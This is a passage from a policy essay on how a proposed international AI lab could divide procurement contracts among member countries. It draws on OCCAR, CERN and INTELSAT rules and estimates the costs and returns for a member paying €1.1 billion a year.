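The Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation (OCCAR) buys military equipment for several European governments, which once insisted on strict national work shares. According to OCCAR's *Policies & Methods*, experience showed that such shares reduced the benefits of competition. Britain, France, Germany and Italy therefore agreed in 1998 to balance work shares across all programmes over several years, rather than within each one. Under their agreement, printed in the UK Government's *Convention on the Establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation* (2007), most contracts go to the most competitive bidder. For the first three years, OCCAR's board was also to act if a country's firms received orders worth less than 66% of what the country had paid into a programme, or if the overall imbalance passed 4%.

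This would suit a lab that needs chips quickly, because it could place a large order now and restore the balance later. A country due €300 million of work a year might get €100 million one year and €500 million the next. The convention also lets OCCAR restrict bidding, for security reasons, to firms from participating countries. But OCCAR can offset work on one weapon with work on another, while a lab that spends most of its money on computing has less other work to offer. Most OCCAR decisions also need unanimity, so a country that had won too much work could block efforts to restore the balance.

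CERN applies its preference to individual orders. Under CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025), a country with a return coefficient below 1 is "poorly balanced". Suppose France is well balanced and Germany is poorly balanced, and a French firm offers to supply pumps for €10 million while a German firm asks for €11.5 million. Because the German bid is within 20% of the lowest, the German firm may cut its price to €10 million and take the contract. CERN pays no more, but the French firm loses the order despite making the lowest initial bid.

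The preference hasn't produced balance. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 24 countries as poorly balanced for supplies in the year to February 2027, and 12 as well balanced. It doesn't show how far short the 24 are, and some of them may make little that CERN needs. CERN can also hold tenders open only to firms from the twelve least balanced members. In *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, Lara, CERN's head of procurement, said an earlier way of choosing those countries produced a "yo-yo effect", because CERN could no longer approach a country's firms through such tenders once its coefficient rose above 0.4. Lara also complained of slow procedures for fairly small contracts and a falling number of bids.

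A joint AI lab could apply CERN's rule when buying pumps, cables and cooling equipment. The rule would do little for chips, since most member countries have no firm that could match Nvidia's offer at any price. CERN's tenders are normally open only to firms in member countries, according to CERN training slides. Such a limit helps control who handles the equipment, but it would shut out Nvidia if the United States stayed outside the lab. Approval by CERN's finance committee can add up to 12 weeks, according to other CERN slides.

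CERN's rule for assigning goods to countries also has a loophole. It credits the country where goods are made or "undergo the last major transformation". If mounting chips in racks counted as a major transformation, an AI lab using the same rule could count a huge chip purchase as Polish industrial return because a factory in Poland mounted the chips. The lab's accounts would look balanced, while most of the money went to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

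INTELSAT, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, awarded contracts without regard to balance. The procurement clause of its founding agreement, reproduced in JAXA's *Article XIII*, called for open international tenders, with contracts going to the bidder offering the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If two bids were equally good, INTELSAT was to choose the one that would encourage worldwide competition. Of these rules, this one is the best for buying chips, because it rewards early delivery, but the worst for creating supporters in countries with weak industries. A worldwide tender would also be awkward for a lab that wanted to vet everyone who touched its machines, although INTELSAT allowed some exceptions to open bidding.

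INTELSAT didn't need industrial return because its members wanted to use the satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, INTELSAT launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. The procurement clause can't have contributed to this, since the agreement containing it took effect only in 1973. INTELSAT then faced competition from domestic satellites, regional satellites and finally fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001. A joint AI lab would face such competition from its first day, because its members can already buy access to good models.

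The lab could combine these rules by buying chips on quality, price and delivery, leaving chip spending out of the balance, and sharing out the remaining work over several years. Only firms and institutes from member countries could bid for work involving the lab's models and data. This combination would protect speed and security fairly well but leave much less money to share.

### What a country would get for €1.1 billion

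Suppose the members pay €11 billion a year, close to CFG's estimate, and 65% of it goes to chip makers and other suppliers outside the membership. Firms in member countries then compete for the remaining €3.85 billion. A country that pays €1.1 billion, a tenth of the total, receives €385 million in contracts at a return coefficient of 1. The lab's accounts show perfect balance, even though the other €715 million of the country's contribution went to suppliers outside the membership.

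The 65% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share that goes to outside suppliers | Left for members' firms | Contracts for a country paying €1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | €6.5 billion | €646 million |
| 57% | €4.7 billion | €471 million |
| 65% | €3.85 billion | €385 million |
| 80% | €2.2 billion | €220 million |

The first two rows use the costing by Juijn and colleagues, in which chips take 41% of the budget, the equipment that connects them 16%, and salaries 14%. Salaries go to staff, not firms, so if the chips and connecting equipment also come from abroad, the country's contracts fall to €314 million. Most of that is for buildings and electricity, which a country without a site could hardly supply. Such a country might therefore fall well short of a coefficient of 1, however hard the lab tried.

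In-kind contributions would not avoid the problem. A host could cover part of its share by constructing a building or supplying power, and nearly all of that money would be spent at home. But the members would still need €7.15 billion in cash for outside suppliers, so the more some of them paid in kind, the more cash the others would have to provide.

Bringing the United States into the lab could make the other members' returns look worse. Suppose it joins, the total budget stays the same, and €5 billion of the spending on outside suppliers now counts as American return. The country in the example still pays €1.1 billion and wins €385 million. But the total going to members' firms rises from €3.85 billion to €8.85 billion, so the country's share of contracts falls from 10% to 4.4%. Its return coefficient drops from 1 to 0.44, even though its firms win as much work as before.

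The country would get back 35% of its payment, which is unusually low. Under OCCAR's old safety net, a return below 66% was a reason to act. Moving contracts between members can't fix the shortfall, because the members as a group also get back only 35%.

Administering even the smaller sum would be a big job. CERN spent 633 million Swiss francs on purchases in 2025, and the AI lab's contracts in member countries alone would be worth five or six times as much. According to Lara, each member of CERN's procurement staff was already handling twice as many procedures as in 2019.

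### Paying members back in computing time

The lab could make up the missing €715 million by giving each country computing time. If it reserved 30% of its capacity for members and divided that according to what they paid, the country in the example would get a tenth of it. Valued at the lab's own cost, this would be worth €330 million a year, less than half of the gap. To close the gap, the lab would have to reserve 65% of its capacity for members. It would then be closer to a purchasing club for computing time, which Vienna's deputy mayor complained the EU's gigafactories had become.

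Computing time might create better supporters than an equal amount of building work, because its users have a continuing reason to support the lab. The lab could tie computing time to payment. If a government paid only 80% of what it owed, its researchers would lose 20% of their hours in the next quarter and would know that their government was responsible. In ITER, by contrast, a member that pays late passes much of the cost of the delay to its partners.

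The weakness is that a government could buy replacement computing time from a cloud company. Researchers would fight harder for something they couldn't get elsewhere, such as enough chips for one very large experiment or permission to study a powerful model's internals.

Model access has a different problem, of the kind Olson described, which is that people have little reason to pay for something they will get anyway. Petropoulos and colleagues would release the lab's safer models for anyone to use, license riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on the lab's own computers. Brundage wants to give people around the world remote access to the most capable AI, perhaps with limits on use. Forethought would let non-members buy access too, if they agreed not to train rival models. There are good reasons to share access this widely, but it means a country that left the lab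 might lose very little.

If only member countries had access to the lab's models, companies there would have a clearer reason to defend the lab. A hospital supplier that had built a product on one of the models would have to pay to rebuild and retest it on another if it lost access. However, the models most suitable for such limits are the dangerous ones. Few organisations would have permission to use them, and some of those, such as security agencies, don't campaign in public.

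The value of trained staff is harder to estimate. CFG's plan has 3,000 employees, who cost an average of €500,000 a year each. If a tenth of them came from the country in the example and later went home, it would gain 300 people with rare experience. Even if each added as much to the economy as they had cost the lab, that would be €150 million a year, about a fifth of the gap. Universities would lobby for the places, as Austrian physicists did for CERN, and are well organised to do so, but the places would account for only a small part of a large bill.

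Shares in the lab would please a finance ministry if they ever paid a dividend, but they would probably create little local support because nobody's job depends on them. If a country could keep its shares after leaving, they would also give it no reason to stay. The right to buy advanced chips, which Forethought proposes, is a stronger incentive. Cloud companies and universities throughout a member country would suffer if they lost it, and they would object loudly. But this only works if the members control nearly all of the chip supply, and voters might come to resent the lab for using the threat of a penalty to keep their country in.

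### The cost of going slowly

Sharing out work can slow a lab before and after it buys the chips. Before the lab places an order, officials have to calculate which countries are due more work, and bidders have to find suitable partners. Afterwards, chips spread over many sites may achieve less than the same number in one place. Juijn and colleagues set the limit at five campuses with 40,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips each. They thought one such campus could train a model to match the largest that companies were developing in 2024. If the lab divided the same 200,000 superchips equally among 33 members, each would get about 6,000.

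A generation of AI chips leads the market for roughly two years. CFG planned in 2024 to use GB200s in 2026, but by late 2026 manufacturers were already pricing data centres around Nvidia's next design. Older chips are still useful, but if arguments over contracts delayed an order by six months, the lab would lose a quarter of its time with the best chips. The EU's gigafactory competition will have taken nearly two years to go from the first call for interest to the choice of winners, almost as long as one generation leads the market.

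The price of using AI falls even faster. Juijn and colleagues report that a small OpenAI model from 2024 performed about as well as the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and was 100 to 200 times cheaper. On the more cautious assumption that the cost of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs €1 million today would cost about €77,000 in a year. A slow lab could spend billions on a model when, by the time it was ready, its members could buy an equivalent cheaply from a company.

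For some purposes, the falling price is a reason to wait. A trustworthy model for hospitals, for example, would be much cheaper if governments didn't mind it being a year behind the best. The falling price also affects what the lab should promise its members, because a fixed share of its newest machines would keep more of its value than a fixed amount of work from today's models, which would soon be worth very little.

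The lab could also buy in stages. Chatham House notes that AI computers are modular, so a lab could expand faster than earlier big science projects did. It could order the first batch of chips centrally, then negotiate over the contracts for later buildings while researchers used the first machines. ITER couldn't do this because it can't run without a complete vacuum vessel.

### Is steadier membership worth a weaker lab?

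Juijn and colleagues make the main case for putting performance first. They see AI as a market in which the best product takes most of the customers, so a slightly worse model may attract almost none. Good researchers would also leave a lab with old chips. The lab would then lose the users and scientists who might have defended it, and its remaining supporters would be the builders and the electricity company. NASA's Lunar Gateway had contractors in several countries, but they couldn't save it once NASA wanted something else.

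But a fast lab is not much use if its members stop paying halfway through. Suppose a return rule adds 10% to the cost of the €3.85 billion of shared work, or €385 million a year. Losing the country in the example would cost €1.1 billion a year. The rule would pay for itself if it made that country's departure 35 percentage points less likely, or three such departures about 12 points less likely each. Little of the evidence from ITER, ESA or the space station suggests that contracts have so large an effect. But one departure might encourage others, which would make preventing it more valuable. This calculation also leaves out delay, which could easily cost more than the 10%.

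How a joint lab should share out work depends mostly on its purpose. If it exists to compete with the leading companies, even a modest delay could make it fail, and return rules should not apply to the chips. But Juijn and colleagues advise against trying to beat American companies at their current methods, and would rather fund several neglected approaches to trustworthy AI. Chatham House expects that a lab working on safety would probably not control the most capable systems. Much of its research could be done on year-old chips, in institutes spread over many countries. For such a lab, giving up some speed to keep its members looks reasonable.

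Research programmes are probably the best thing to share out. A data centre can be let to another tenant, but an institute created to study one problem might have no other funding. Giving each member one substantial institute would build more support than giving it dozens of small orders, since studies of legislators suggest that the size of the local stake matters. A national government could still offer to take over the institute's funding, as Britain did for fusion when it stayed out of ITER. That offer would be less attractive if the institute's work depended on the lab's largest machines.

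Forethought would also let the founders block one another by giving each of them part of the encrypted models and requiring two-thirds of them to agree before anyone could use the whole. All the founders would have switches that could shut down the data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project, and they might do that, but they would do less to keep a small member in. With nine founders, any three could leave and the other six could still unlock the models, provided they still had the pieces.

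### How to tell whether anyone would defend the lab

A map of suppliers or a long list of towns that want a data centre shows only that people would like the money. The members could look for better evidence well before one of them threatened to leave:

- Some firms or institutes in each country get a large part of their income from the lab, and the work has years left to run.
- Those organisations lobby before budget votes without the lab having to ask them. Parliamentary evidence and lobbying registers would show some of this.
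- Legislators from places with contracts support the lab more often than colleagues from the same party without them, particularly when party leaders want to cut it.
- People complain when their government pays late or pays too little. If they protest only when a local site might close, they are defending the site and may not care about the lab.
- Recipients still want their country to stay after the government has offered them the same money for a national programme. This is the hardest test to pass, and British fusion researchers apparently failed it in 2023.
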